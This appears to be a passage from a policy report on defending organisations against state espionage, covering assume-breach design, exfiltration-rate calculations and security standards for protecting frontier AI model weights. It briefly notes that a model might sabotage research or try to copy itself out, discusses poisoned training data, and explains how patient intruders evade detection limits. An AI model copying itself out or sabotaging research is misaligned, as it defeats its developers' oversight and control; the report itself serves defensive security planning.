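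A company might read free threat reports, install its updates and hold one joint exercise a year between testers and defenders, without choosing a particular attacker to imitate. If it earned 14 of the 35 points for intelligence, 20 of the 40 for defence and 5 of the 25 for testing, it would score 39 out of 100. INFORM then sorts possible improvements by how much they would help and how hard they would be. Basing the annual exercise on a real attacker might well be an easy place to start.

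INFORM gives more credit for tracking how attackers behave than for collecting the internet addresses and file signatures they have used, which attackers can change quickly. That is sensible, but the Center for Threat-Informed Defense set the scoring weights using its "best engineering judgment" and describes the model as a hypothesis to revise as evidence comes in. A company that never tested anything could still score 75. For now, a high score reflects a company's own account of how it works and is weak evidence that it could stop an intelligence service.

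### Techniques that nobody has reported

The main objection to using threat mapping against top-tier states is that ATT&CK is least likely to include the methods of the best intelligence services. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that organisations never publicly report the vast majority of the incidents they discover. RAND's experts thought the same of state attacks in particular. Some intrusions are also never discovered. If ATT&CK does not list a technique for a group, the group may never have used it, or may have used it for years without getting caught.

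Gaps in public reporting affect the weight given to each technique as well as the list of techniques. Suppose an intelligence service runs 100 operations, 50 by phishing and 50 by tampering with a supplier's updates. Victims discover and report 40 of the phishing operations but only five of the others. Analysts who rely on the public record would conclude that the service uses phishing eight times as often, though it uses both methods equally.

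In the worked example, suppose the service gets in through a tampered update, without phishing or a stolen login. Without those two rows, the login keys' score drops from 6.5 points to 1.5, and they fall from first place to third. The agency would have spent $260,000 mainly on blocking a route the service did not take.

Automated detection has a similar weakness. Tools that rely on written rules cover only a fraction of ATT&CK, according to *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026), and cannot identify variants that nobody has modelled. A state's intelligence service can also use ATT&CK to plan operations around common defences, as Strom and colleagues recommend red teams do.

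Defenders can also turn ATT&CK into another checklist, marking each technique as covered once they have some control or alert for it. Strom and colleagues warn against this and call full coverage unrealistic. One of their examples is ipconfig, a Windows command that displays a computer's network settings. A company could record every use of ipconfig and mark the technique as covered, but an intruder can get the same information with a different command. If the company raised an alert for each use, its analysts would spend much of their time investigating administrators who were fixing network faults.

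Official scores may make this worse. GovRAMP, which vets cloud services for state and local governments, already uses values based on ATT&CK in one of its scoring programmes. That is probably better than counting every control equally, but it also gives providers a reason to focus on raising their scores.

### Steps that are hard to avoid

An intelligence service that breaks in by a new method usually still has to find out where it is, get access to more accounts, reach the files it wants and copy them out. *Investigating co-occurrences of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2022) found that only 44 of the 188 techniques were used by at least a tenth of the catalogued adversaries. Defenders can therefore prepare for a fairly small number of common techniques and have some chance of catching an attacker whose first move they did not foresee. The State Department's mailbox rule worked this way.

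This reply is persuasive but has limits. The 44 techniques are common among attackers who were caught, and a patient intelligence service can choose from the other 144. Some of the most common steps are also hard to block. Rahman and Williams found that 42 per cent of catalogued adversaries gathered basic information about the computer they had entered. No control is linked to this technique, and it looks much like an administrator's normal work. The Exchange Online intruders skipped most of the usual steps because they never had to enter their victims' networks.

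Defenders can still plan better around the common steps than around a guess about how a state will get in. When the tampered update replaced phishing in the worked example, isolating the server lost only 1.5 of its 5.5 points, because the attacker still had to reach the drawings and get them out. An agency that doubts the public record of a state's methods therefore has a good reason to isolate the server before buying the keys.

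## Designing for an intruder already inside

Isolating the drawings server makes sense however the intruder gets in. Engineers who plan a whole system on this basis assume breach, as testers do when they start from inside a network. Assuming breach takes more work in design than in testing, because engineers have to ask what an intruder could do with each machine and account, and then limit the damage as far as their resources allow.

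### From the NSA's warning to zero trust

In 2010 Debora Plunkett headed the NSA's Information Assurance Directorate, which was responsible for protecting national security networks. She spoke at a forum on 16 December, according to eWeek, soon after WikiLeaks began publishing American diplomatic cables. "The most sophisticated adversaries are going to go unnoticed on our networks," she said, according to Fox News. She also said the NSA had to assume "all the components of our system are not safe", according to a longer quotation on the security blog Securosis.

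Rash (2010), in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step*, wrote that her statement "wasn't exactly a revelation", since good layered security had always allowed for breaches. But the statement carried unusual weight because it came from an agency that defended secret networks and also broke into other countries' networks.

Acting on the assumption that an intruder was already inside was harder than making it. Securosis's analyst supposed that the NSA would divide its networks into compartments and plan for recovery, but found the problem "mind-boggling" when he tried to think it through. Help Net Security's *NSA considers its networks compromised* reports that the NSA turned to standardization, constant auditing and new sensors. The first two are familiar from compliance regimes, but they also make sense here because a machine that an intruder has altered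 is easier to spot among identical ones.

Microsoft's engineers later adopted the same premise for the company's cloud services. One team attacked the live services while another tried to detect and expel it, and Microsoft timed both. These exercises did not stop Storm-0558, which used a stolen key to get into far more mailboxes than the key should have opened.

Zero trust treats every request for access as if it could come from an intruder already inside the network. NIST described it in *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207) in 2020, and OMB's M-22-09 later gave agencies deadlines for adopting parts of it. In an older design, an engineer who logged in to the agency's office network could try to connect to any server on it, and so could anyone who had her password. Under zero trust, when she tries to reach the server that holds a project's drawings, a gateway passes her request to a decision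 service. The service checks who she is, whether her laptop is secure and whether she is entitled to that project. If it approves, the gateway connects her only to that server, and only for that session.

This concentrates trust in the decision service and the login system behind it. NIST warned that an attacker who subverts the decision process could get access that the rules forbid. The Exchange Online intruders did something similar by forging login tokens that the mail service accepted.

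### The cyber resiliency framework

Zero trust mainly governs who gets access to what. Cyber resiliency also covers how a system should hold up after an attacker has got past those rules. *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021), a guide written for NIST and MITRE, defines it as the ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks and other adverse conditions. Ross and colleagues assume that the attacker will breach the defences and stay for a long time, and when they announced a draft they described their approach as defending systems "from the inside out".

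The four verbs in the definition are the framework's goals. To anticipate an attack, the imaginary agency must plan for events such as discovering malicious code in a supplier's product. To withstand one, it must keep certifying equipment during the attack, which it may do without knowing it is under attack. To recover, it must restore whatever the attacker damaged. It is hard to decide how far to trust the restored system, because an intruder can use the confusion to establish a new foothold. To adapt, the agency changes its systems or working methods as threats and technology change.

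Engineers start their analysis from eight more specific objectives. The examples below are for the imaginary agency:

| Objective | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent or avoid | Stop an attack from succeeding | Keep the drawings server off the internet |
| Prepare | Have realistic plans for trouble | Rehearse the loss of an administrator's account |
| Continue | Keep essential work going | Certify urgent equipment from a separate copy |
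| Constrain | Limit the damage | Let engineers open only their current projects |
| Reconstitute | Restore work with trustworthy parts | Rebuild the server from a verified copy |
| Understand | Know what depends on what, and its condition | Map every machine that can reach the server |
| Transform | Change working practices | Require two people to approve a bulk export |
| Re-architect | Change the system's structure | Split the drawings among several stores |

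The framework lists 14 techniques for meeting these objectives. Ross and colleagues separate techniques that depend on detecting the attacker from those that don't, because an intruder may go undetected for years or forever. Malicious code in a router's firmware, for instance, starts before the operating system and is extremely hard to find. An attacker can also tamper with the tools programmers use to build software, or with the design of a chip.

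Eight techniques, including deception, diversity and non-persistence, can work even if nobody detects the attack. So can network barriers set up in advance and some ways of restricting privileges. Two other techniques, analytic monitoring and contextual awareness, directly involve detection. This distinction matters more against a spy than against a ransomware gang, because the gang eventually tells the victim about the attack.

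### What five of the techniques do to an intruder

Suppose a foreign service controls an engineer's office computer and knows her password.

Segmentation separates parts of a system according to how important and trustworthy they are. If the drawings server accepts connections only through one gateway, the intruder must get through that gateway or find a way round it. The barrier can be anything from a firewall rule to a physically separate network. The barrier also becomes a target, and a software barrier may have flaws.

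Restricting privileges limits what an intruder can reach with the stolen login. If the engineer can open only the three projects she is working on, the intruder gets three sets of drawings and has to steal more accounts to get the rest. For the most sensitive operations, the agency can require two people to approve a command, so a foreign service would have to recruit or impersonate both.

Non-persistence means keeping a resource only as long as someone needs it. The agency might rebuild the gateway from a trusted copy every night, which would delete any program the intruder had installed there. He would have to break in again the next day, and each attempt would give the defenders another chance to notice him. Rebuilding does not help if he has tampered with the trusted copy or the gateway's firmware. It can also destroy evidence, so the agency should store its logs elsewhere.

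Diversity means using different products so that one flaw does not expose every system. Its value depends heavily on how the products are arranged. Suppose each of two products has a 10 per cent chance of containing a flaw that the intruder can exploit, and the chances are independent. If the intruder must get through both products in turn, he succeeds 1 per cent of the time. If the agency keeps a full copy of the drawings on each, he needs to get through only one and succeeds 19 per cent of the time. The second arrangement would help the agency keep working after an attack but would make theft easier.

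Using diverse products also conflicts with the NSA's standardization, which makes altered machines easier to spot. Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues (2021), in *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information*, acknowledge that identical equipment is cheaper and simpler to run, and that adding different products may introduce new vulnerabilities. They therefore suggest diversity for certain critical components, not for everything an organisation buys.

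Deception gives the intruder false information. Besides decoy passwords, the agency could plant a marked file that reveals when somebody has taken it. It could also mix false drawings with real ones, so that the foreign service would not know which to believe. False drawings of electrical equipment could be dangerous, because an engineer might certify a device from the wrong one. NIST advises anyone who plants false information to plan how to limit legitimate users' exposure to it.

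Some of these measures interfere with one another, so engineers have to make trade-offs. If the agency keeps moving the drawings between servers, they are harder for the intruder to find, but the servers are also harder for administrators to monitor and repair. Ross and colleagues describe the resiliency guide as a tutorial and expect organisations to select and adapt its techniques.

### Putting the premise into contracts

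NIST's enhanced security requirements, SP 800-172, turn much of this engineering advice into a list that the government can enforce by contract. They protect controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, when a contractor holds it for a critical programme or another especially valuable purpose. They supplement SP 800-171, the ordinary list for contractors, which NIST did not design to counter advanced persistent threats.

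Ross and colleagues sort the enhanced requirements into three strategies, and some requirements serve more than one:

- **Penetration-resistant architecture** makes it harder to get in and move around. Examples are isolated networks and a rule that unknown devices may not connect.
- **Damage-limiting operations** help staff to find an intruder and reduce the harm. A contractor might run a SOC, search its networks for hidden attackers and prepare an incident response team.
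- **Designing for cyber resiliency and survivability** covers measures such as diversity, deception, and moving or splitting up data.

Each requirement also lists its expected effects on the attacker, such as diverting, delaying or exposing him. Agencies should ideally choose from all three strategies and seek as many kinds of effect as they can. A contractor that spent everything on keeping intruders out would respond poorly to one who got in.

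SP 800-172 therefore turns the assume-breach principle into compliance requirements. It is also threat-informed, since one of its requirements is that contractors reassess their defences against current threat intelligence. But like most compliance lists, it is flexible. Agencies decide which requirements apply and how often contractors must carry out certain tasks, and contractors have wide freedom in how they comply. Penetration tests are a requirement, but red-team exercises are only an optional supplement. The 2021 edition added nothing on logging or physical protection, though both matter against an intelligence service.

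The Pentagon uses part of the list in its programme for checking contractors' security, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The top tier, Level 3, adds 24 of the enhanced requirements to the 110 in SP 800-171, according to FutureFeed, a compliance software vendor. *CMMC Level 3* (2024), a guide by the law firm McDermott, explains that a contractor must first get a perfect Level 2 score from an outside assessor. This order is sensible because decoys are of little use to a company that doesn't protect its real passwords.

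The Pentagon's selection includes isolation, threat hunting and penetration tests, but omits the requirements for deception, diversity, unpredictability and relocating data, as well as two-person approval. Even the top tier therefore uses little of the third strategy. Cost may be one reason. Another may be that an assessor can more easily check whether a network is separate than whether a decoy would fool a spy.

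On 13 May 2026, NIST released the final text of Revision 3 of *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026), together with procedures for assessing compliance. Revision 3 replaced the 2021 edition and expanded the requirements on access, network segmentation, asset management and supply chains. Ross and Pillitteri (2025) explained in the final draft that they based some additions on recent threat intelligence and data from attacks. They also removed outdated requirements and made others more specific, so that contractors and assessors would have less room to disagree.

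CMMC did not change with it, and the CMMC rule in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, still names the February 2021 edition. *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026), a law firm's alert, advises companies to plan for the new controls before the Pentagon adopts them. Until it does, a contractor can pass the Pentagon's most demanding assessment against a list that NIST has replaced.

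### A race between copying and detection

An intruder who reaches the drawings still has to copy them off the server. The agency can slow the theft by limiting how much data may leave the server each second, a measure that also appears in security standards for AI developers. Whether this helps depends on how quickly somebody notices the copying.

Suppose the server holds 1 terabyte of drawings, or 8 trillion bits, and the limit is 10 megabits per second. Copying everything takes 800,000 seconds, about 9.3 days. Suppose also that the defenders are equally likely to notice at every moment until they do, which gives what statisticians call an exponential distribution. If T is the copying time and m is the average time to detection, the chance that the thief finishes unseen is:

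P = e^(−T/m)

With an average detection time of 3 days, T/m is about 3.1 and P is about 5 per cent. With an average of 150 days, roughly as long as CISA's SILENTSHIELD team went unnoticed, P is about 94 per cent. Other limits give these results:

| Limit per second | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Chance of finishing unseen, 3-day average | Chance of finishing unseen, 150-day average |
|---|---|---|---|
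| 1 megabit | 93 days | Almost 0 | 54% |
| 10 megabits | 9.3 days | 5% | 94% |
| 100 megabits | 22 hours | 73% | 99% |
| 10 gigabits | 800 seconds | 99.7% | Almost 100% |

If an intruder can copy data out at 10 gigabits per second, detection helps little unless it happens within minutes. Limiting the transfer speed is also of little use if the organisation takes five months to notice anything. Protection depends only on the ratio between the time needed to copy the data and the time needed to detect the intruder, so halving the permitted speed helps exactly as much as halving the average detection time.

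To keep the thief's chance of success down to 1 per cent, copying has to take about 4.6 times as long as the average detection. An agency that takes 3 days on average to detect an intruder can set the limit at 6.7 megabits per second. One that takes 150 days would need a limit of 0.13 megabits per second. At that rate, a single 100-megabyte drawing would take about 100 minutes to leave the server, and the engineers would probably demand an exception within a week, which the thief could also use.

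The calculation assumes that the attacker needs the whole terabyte, cannot compress it and must use the limited connection. It also assumes that he copies at full speed, that the defenders can stop him the moment they notice, and that their chance of noticing does not depend on how he behaves. A patient attacker can make nearly all of these assumptions false.

The intruder might copy at a tenth of the permitted speed so that the traffic looks like ordinary work. The theft would then take 93 days, but if the slower pace raised the average detection time from 3 days to 150, his chance of finishing unseen would rise from 5 per cent to 54 per cent. Taking only the most valuable tenth of the drawings at full speed would give him a 73 per cent chance. An insider with a portable drive could avoid the connection entirely.

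The average can also hide a blind spot. Suppose one intruder in five uses a method that the agency's alerts don't cover, while the defenders detect the others in 3 days on average. The overall chance of an unseen theft is then about 24 per cent, nearly five times the original figure. A foreign service could find such a blind spot by reading the defenders' detection rules, as CISA's testers did.

Detection also does not recover data that has already been stolen. If the intruder can get back in after each discovery and resume where he stopped, the defenders would catch him about three times, on average, before he had the full terabyte. Each discovery might make the next entry harder, but an attacker with years to spend can still succeed after several failures. The agency should therefore treat the 5 per cent as the result for an intruder in a hurry, which a state does not have to be.

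### Evidence that these measures work

Much of the public evidence comes from individual cases, such as CISA's red-team tests. At the SILENTSHIELD agency, the testers lacked logins and could not get beyond one group of servers until they tried phishing. At the water utility, a barrier kept testers out of the industrial systems but did not protect employees' mailboxes. An organisation therefore has to decide what it most wants to protect before deciding where to put barriers.

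These cases do not show how often the defensive techniques would stop a state. Ross and colleagues analyse only the potential effects of each kind of measure on the attacker techniques in ATT&CK. To measure actual effects, researchers would need comparable systems with and without the measure, and testers who did not know which was which. Deception would suit such an experiment fairly well, because researchers could plant decoys in some copies of a network and time how long skilled testers took to reach the same file in each.

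Most organisations instead measure what they have installed. The agency could report that it has 12 network segments and 40 decoys, but if one administrator's account controls all 12 segments, an intruder who steals that account can move between all of them. Those counts would be as misleading as a low iPost score at an embassy the scanner had missed. An assume-breach test would be more informative if the agency recorded how far the testers got, how long it took and when anyone noticed.

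### Complexity, cost and secrets

Critics can also object that resiliency makes systems more complicated, which leaves more room for mistakes. NIST concedes part of this objection. A system that keeps moving its data makes work for the defenders as well as the attacker, so an organisation has to update its management tools and retrain its staff. Smaller organisations may find diversity impractical. An agency with an incomplete list of its servers, like several that auditors examined, cannot reliably separate them from one another, and would gain more from finishing the list than from resiliency measures.

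When an enhanced requirement is too difficult or expensive, NIST suggests that a contractor hire an outside provider. This can give a small firm a security operations center that it couldn't staff itself. But it also lets the provider see the firm's networks, and perhaps access them, which a foreign intelligence service could exploit by breaking into the provider. The contractor would therefore have to assume that the provider has been breached as well.

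For an organisation that keeps secrets, the most serious objection is that recovery comes too late. Ross and colleagues focus on keeping an organisation's work going, but a theft of drawings might not interrupt any work. The agency could rebuild every server from clean copies and certify equipment on schedule while a foreign service studied the drawings. It can replace a stolen password, but the equipment in the drawings may stay in the electricity grid for decades.

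Some of the techniques still help protect secrets because they act before the thief has everything. Segmentation and privilege restriction reduce what one account can reach. If the agency splits the drawings among several stores and no single login opens them all, breaking into one does not yield the whole set. False drawings can make the stolen ones less useful even after the theft. Backups and spare servers do none of this, and every extra full copy gives the thief another place to look. An agency that mainly fears espionage should therefore spend on limiting access and slowing the copying before it pays for faster recovery.

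## Security requirements written for frontier AI developers

The security requirements specialists have written for AI developers also center on limiting access and slowing copying. Model weights are usually far larger than anything a developer needs to send outside its facilities, so a low-bandwidth connection can carry a model's answers without letting a thief copy the weights quickly.

### RAND's five Security Levels

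Most of these requirements use the scale that RAND published in 2024. It has five Security Levels, one for each of RAND's classes of attack operation:

| Level | Attack that the developer should be able to thwart |
|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A lone professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate, or an insider |
| SL4 | A standard operation by a leading cyber power |
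| SL5 | A top-priority operation by the most capable states |

At SL3, a developer must defend the weights against its own staff as well as outsiders. RAND's most urgent recommendations were to keep the weights on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer people access to them, harden the software through which people use the model, and run an insider threat programme. RAND also recommended outside red teams that reasonably simulate the relevant attackers.

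From SL4 upwards, the developer has to expect attacks that use zero-days. RAND proposed defending against the most capable attackers with physical limits on bandwidth, isolated networks for training and research, and new hardware that would run a model without exposing its weights.

A red team can test a claim to SL3 much better than a claim to SL5. Ten experienced testers working for several months would roughly match RAND's criminal syndicate, and a rich company can pay for that. No company can hire a thousand people with secret methods for several years, so an SL5 claim has to depend largely on the system's design.

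The levels are informed guesses. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, calls the defences recommended for each level "preliminary". Nobody has shown that a developer with the SL4 defences would withstand the attacks that SL4 is meant to stop.

RAND has since extended the scheme to algorithmic insights, the ideas that make a model work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways an attacker could obtain them and propose five matching levels of protection. An employee can give away such an idea in a short conversation, so limiting bandwidth does little to protect it.

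### A draft standard for SL5

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* called for a national effort to bring American AI systems up to the highest security level, SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is working out how to do this. It wants AI developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The group also plans to build prototypes of new safeguards, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

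*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the task force's first draft, version 0.1, released in March 2026 and updated in June. Its credited contributors include people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, as well as Rob Joyce, the former NSA official who had urged companies to get the basics right, though they may not all endorse the whole draft.

The draft contains 43 controls from ten families. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings, specially designed chips and vetted staff. A developer would also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, and later versions of the draft will add these.

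Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as an overlay on NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, because high-security organisations already use the catalogue, have tested it in practice, and could easily adopt an overlay. An overlay also shows only what is new for SL5, so readers don't have to search for it among hundreds of familiar controls. NIST is writing its own voluntary overlays for AI systems.

The task force chose its controls in a threat-informed way, although the result looks like a compliance list. It started from RAND's top class of attacker and looked for controls that might stop such an attacker, whereas under NIST's ordinary process officials rate a system by the harm its loss would do.

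Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer whose models are close to doing AI research on their own. Such a developer would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so cutting the model off from the internet would be more realistic. They want to protect the weights, the research that would help a rival build a similar model, the data that goes into the model, and the model's answers, which a rival could use to train an imitation. They also recognise that a model might sabotage research or try to copy itself out, but this version has no controls aimed specifically at those risks.

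### How the draft would slow a thief

The draft calls for a network with no outside connections. The weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", smaller isolated networks within it that run only approved and digitally signed code. Researchers may not write and run code interactively in the enclaves. Experiments designed by AI models run elsewhere on the network, where they cannot reach the weights directly.

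Control SC-7(10) limits how much data can leave an enclave. NIST's version requires organisations to prevent data theft and test whether they have done so. The task force adds a hardware-enforced cap, which an intruder who takes over the software cannot raise.

If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and the developer wants copying them to take a year, it would have to cap outgoing data at about 0.5 megabits per second, or roughly 63,000 characters of plain text every second. If defenders took 150 days on average to notice a theft, the thief would have about a 9 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed, according to the formula used for the drawings.

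A year may still be too short against an attacker who has several years. A ten-year limit would allow only about 6,300 characters a second, which a developer whose models write research code day and night might find unworkable. Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending out less, such as by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. They have not settled on a number for the cap because it depends on the model's size and the attacker the developer expects.

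Larger transfers between enclaves would have to be made on encrypted drives. This could make it impractical to train one model at several sites, since the computers normally exchange a lot of data. Using drives would also give an intelligence service a reason to recruit the people who carry them or hold the keys.

The draft requires two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, for links between buildings on the wider network. An attacker has to defeat both to read the traffic.

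The draft requires two authorised staff to approve sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one must come from the most thoroughly vetted of five groups. Only members of that group may enter the secure areas without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. The draft's approval rule is stricter than the Pentagon's top tier for contractors, which left out two-person approval.

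### What the task force has not solved

The draft's vetting is weaker than a government's. Staff would fill in a private version of the US security clearance form, and the most sensitive jobs would also require interviews with applicants and their references. But a company can check the answers only against sources it may lawfully use. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough against a state and say developers may need government help or new legal powers.

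Current AI chips also do not yet meet the draft's requirements. The draft requires chips to keep the model weights hidden even from their host computer, in case an intruder controls it. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host computer's processor for part of this protection, and Nvidia's published security claims exclude physical attacks. Chipmakers have to add such features before they finalise a design, so a developer that waits until it has a dangerous model will be too late to ask for them.

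Nobody knows how to reliably detect training data that an attacker has poisoned. The draft tells developers to hold all outside data in a separate area, screen it automatically and have people review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best current methods are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker, so the draft also tells developers to fund research into better detection. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against a top-tier state, even with two encryption devices.

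Under the draft, a developer's own chief security officer or site security manager would accredit its buildings, whereas American intelligence agencies have official accreditors for their secure facilities. The task force rightly lists this gap among its open questions, because a company under pressure to launch a model would be judging whether its own building was secure enough.

The draft contains little on simulated attacks. None of its 43 controls requires a red-team exercise, and penetration testing appears only in passages copied from NIST. SC-7(10) requires tests in which someone tries to get data out, but each developer decides how often to run them. In the most specific test, a developer must check a sample from each batch of AI chips before accepting it to see, for instance, whether the host computer can read the protected memory and whether the chip rejects unsigned code.

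The focus on long preparation times may explain the omission. The task force plans to build the full standard on a Defense Department level that includes FedRAMP's high baseline, which already requires a red-team exercise but leaves most of the details to the provider. Unless the task force adds a stricter requirement, a developer could claim SL5 after a much easier test than European regulators require of a large bank.

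### Four ways to make developers comply

The SL5 draft is voluntary. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a later RAND study, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined what would make developers follow such requirements. They drew on 17 interviews and on American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals, health care and payment cards. They count seven regimes but list eight.

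The case for intervention is that if a stolen model helps a hostile state, most of the harm falls on people outside the company, so the company has too little reason to prevent the theft. Competition makes this worse, because a developer that spends heavily on security may fall behind one that doesn't. The arguments against intervention are that AI companies already want to protect valuable property, and that strict rules could shut out small firms or slow American developers without slowing Chinese ones.

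Mitch and colleagues found that a regime needs four things: a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a way to enforce it. Their examples mostly show what happens when one is missing. The body that oversees the American electricity grid ran a voluntary scheme for years, but some companies did not fully comply, and in 2005 Congress gave it the power to impose penalties. The office that enforces health privacy rules lost 30 per cent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and breaches rose sharply. Researchers found that some of the scanners used to certify companies for card payments missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

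The evidence against letting companies assess their own compliance is especially strong. The Pentagon once allowed contractors to do this. When its inspector general examined a sample in 2019, some lacked multifactor authentication and others managed known vulnerabilities poorly. Health regulators also found widespread failures when they began auditing organisations that had been assessing themselves. In both cases the organisations had neglected the required controls, so the findings support outside checks but do not show whether those controls would have stopped a nation-state attacker.

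A regulator also has to decide how precise to make its requirements. A detailed rule is easy to check, but it may not fit the site. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that stores dangerous chemicals, where locks and access checks would make more sense than a perimeter fence. A rule that sets only the outcome avoids this problem, but someone competent then has to judge whether the site's plan will work. The US government regulated chemical plants this way, and did not update its cybersecurity guidance for them for more than a decade.

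For AI, Mitch and colleagues compare four options. The ratings are their own judgments:

| Option | Who has to take part | Simulated attacks | Security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | All developers of high-risk models | Penetration tests by government teams | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers whose models federal agencies use | None specified, only scans and outside audits | Medium | Medium |
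| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | None specified, only scans and outside audits | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Government tests for those that want them | Low | Low |

Under government-enforced standards, Congress would create a regulator with power to inspect developers, fine them and suspend their work. The strictest rules would apply to anyone who used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. These developers would have to implement a fixed list of controls and achieve stated outcomes, such as keeping sophisticated state attackers away from the weights. Teams from the NSA or CISA could attack them periodically, and the regulator would use the results to recommend fixes.

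Some government testers have access to classified intelligence about how China and Russia operate, so unlike most hired companies, they can imitate methods that do not appear in a public catalogue such as ATT&CK. Government testers can also stay longer. Mitch and colleagues found that commercial red-team engagements typically last two to three months, while CISA's testers spent five months attacking the SILENTSHIELD agency. But a developer that invites in the NSA gives an intelligence agency a detailed account of its weaknesses and must trust it to keep that account safe.

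Mitch and colleagues intend this option's fixed controls to correspond roughly to SL3 and its outcomes to SL3 and SL4, not SL5. A developer could therefore satisfy the strictest regime they describe and still be unprepared for a top-priority operation.

Mitch and colleagues could not determine which option would work best. They could compare how the regimes secured compliance, but they had little public data on how well the organisations under each regime resisted attacks. They also interviewed few current employees of AI companies.

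### What developers must do now

Existing rules in Europe and the United States resemble parts of these options but are much less specific than the SL5 draft.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the equipment they run on. Companies can use the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply. A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter must write down which attackers its defences should stop. These must include outside attackers who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects.

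The code therefore covers a foreign intelligence service only if the company expects one to attack. Even then, the company decides whether to prepare for a standard operation or a top-priority one. The code calls for documents, safeguards for the weights, independent security reviews and red-teaming. Companies can substitute other safeguards that achieve the same purpose. The code does not specify what result the red team's attack must produce.

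California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. California can penalise a company that breaks its own promises. But the company chooses the controls, and the law sets no minimum level of protection against nation-state attackers, so a developer that promised and delivered only SL2 defences could comply.

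New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. It starts on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Publishing a framework has some value even without a minimum standard, because customers and officials can compare developers' promises. But developers have to leave out details that would help an attacker, so readers may learn that a developer runs red-team tests without learning how hard the tests were.

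Illinois's law adds audits, which could address one weakness of published frameworks by checking whether developers follow them. How much an audit reveals about protection against state attackers depends on the standard the auditor uses. If that standard is the developer's own framework, a developer with a modest plan can pass the audit and still have only modest protection.

The newest American commitment is a voluntary White House accord on advanced AI, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These are mostly arrangements for supervising a company, and none sets a level of protection against a foreign intelligence service. The auditor could find that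 a developer had neglected its own rules, but the government could not enforce the accord in court if the developer then did nothing.

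## What is known about AI developers' actual security

Current laws and voluntary codes let AI developers choose most of their own security measures. Outsiders therefore have to rely on company policies, a few specialists' estimates and press reports of lapses to judge how well model weights are protected. None of this evidence measures how a developer would fare against a foreign intelligence service.

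### What ordinary certificates cover

AI developers that sell to businesses commonly hold the same certificates as other software companies. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm checks a company's controls against published criteria for security and, if the company chooses, other areas such as privacy. In the more demanding version, the firm also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 certification covers how a company manages security, and a FedRAMP authorization applies to a particular cloud service.

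An auditor might confirm that a developer closes all of an employee's accounts within a day of their departure. This is useful, but it doesn't show whether a foreign intelligence service could access the model weights through a current employee.

A certificate also covers only the systems within its stated scope. A developer could certify the service its customers use while researchers keep copies of the weights elsewhere. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, said AI companies still sometimes stored weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

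### Attackers that Anthropic's standard leaves out

Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard in May 2025 with the model Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes two aims, preventing catastrophic misuse and protecting the model's weights from theft. Anthropic adopted the standard as a precaution because it had not established whether the model needed it. Security under the previous level, ASL-2, was meant to stop only opportunistic thieves.

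Anthropic describes ASL-3 as suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers". According to a footnote to its announcement, quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering, the standard excludes sophisticated insiders and most threats from nation states. It covers states that use "non-novel attack chains", meaning sequences of steps that attackers have used before. If Rob Joyce was right that states usually break in by ordinary means, the standard covers many state attacks, at least until a state switches to a new method.

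Anthropic had widened the exclusions on 14 May 2025, in what it called a minor revision. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links safeguards to what a model can do, had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. The standard therefore does not cover an engineer whom a foreign service blackmails into copying a file, even if he has no unusual skill. ASL-3 is narrower in this respect than RAND's SL3, which covers insiders.

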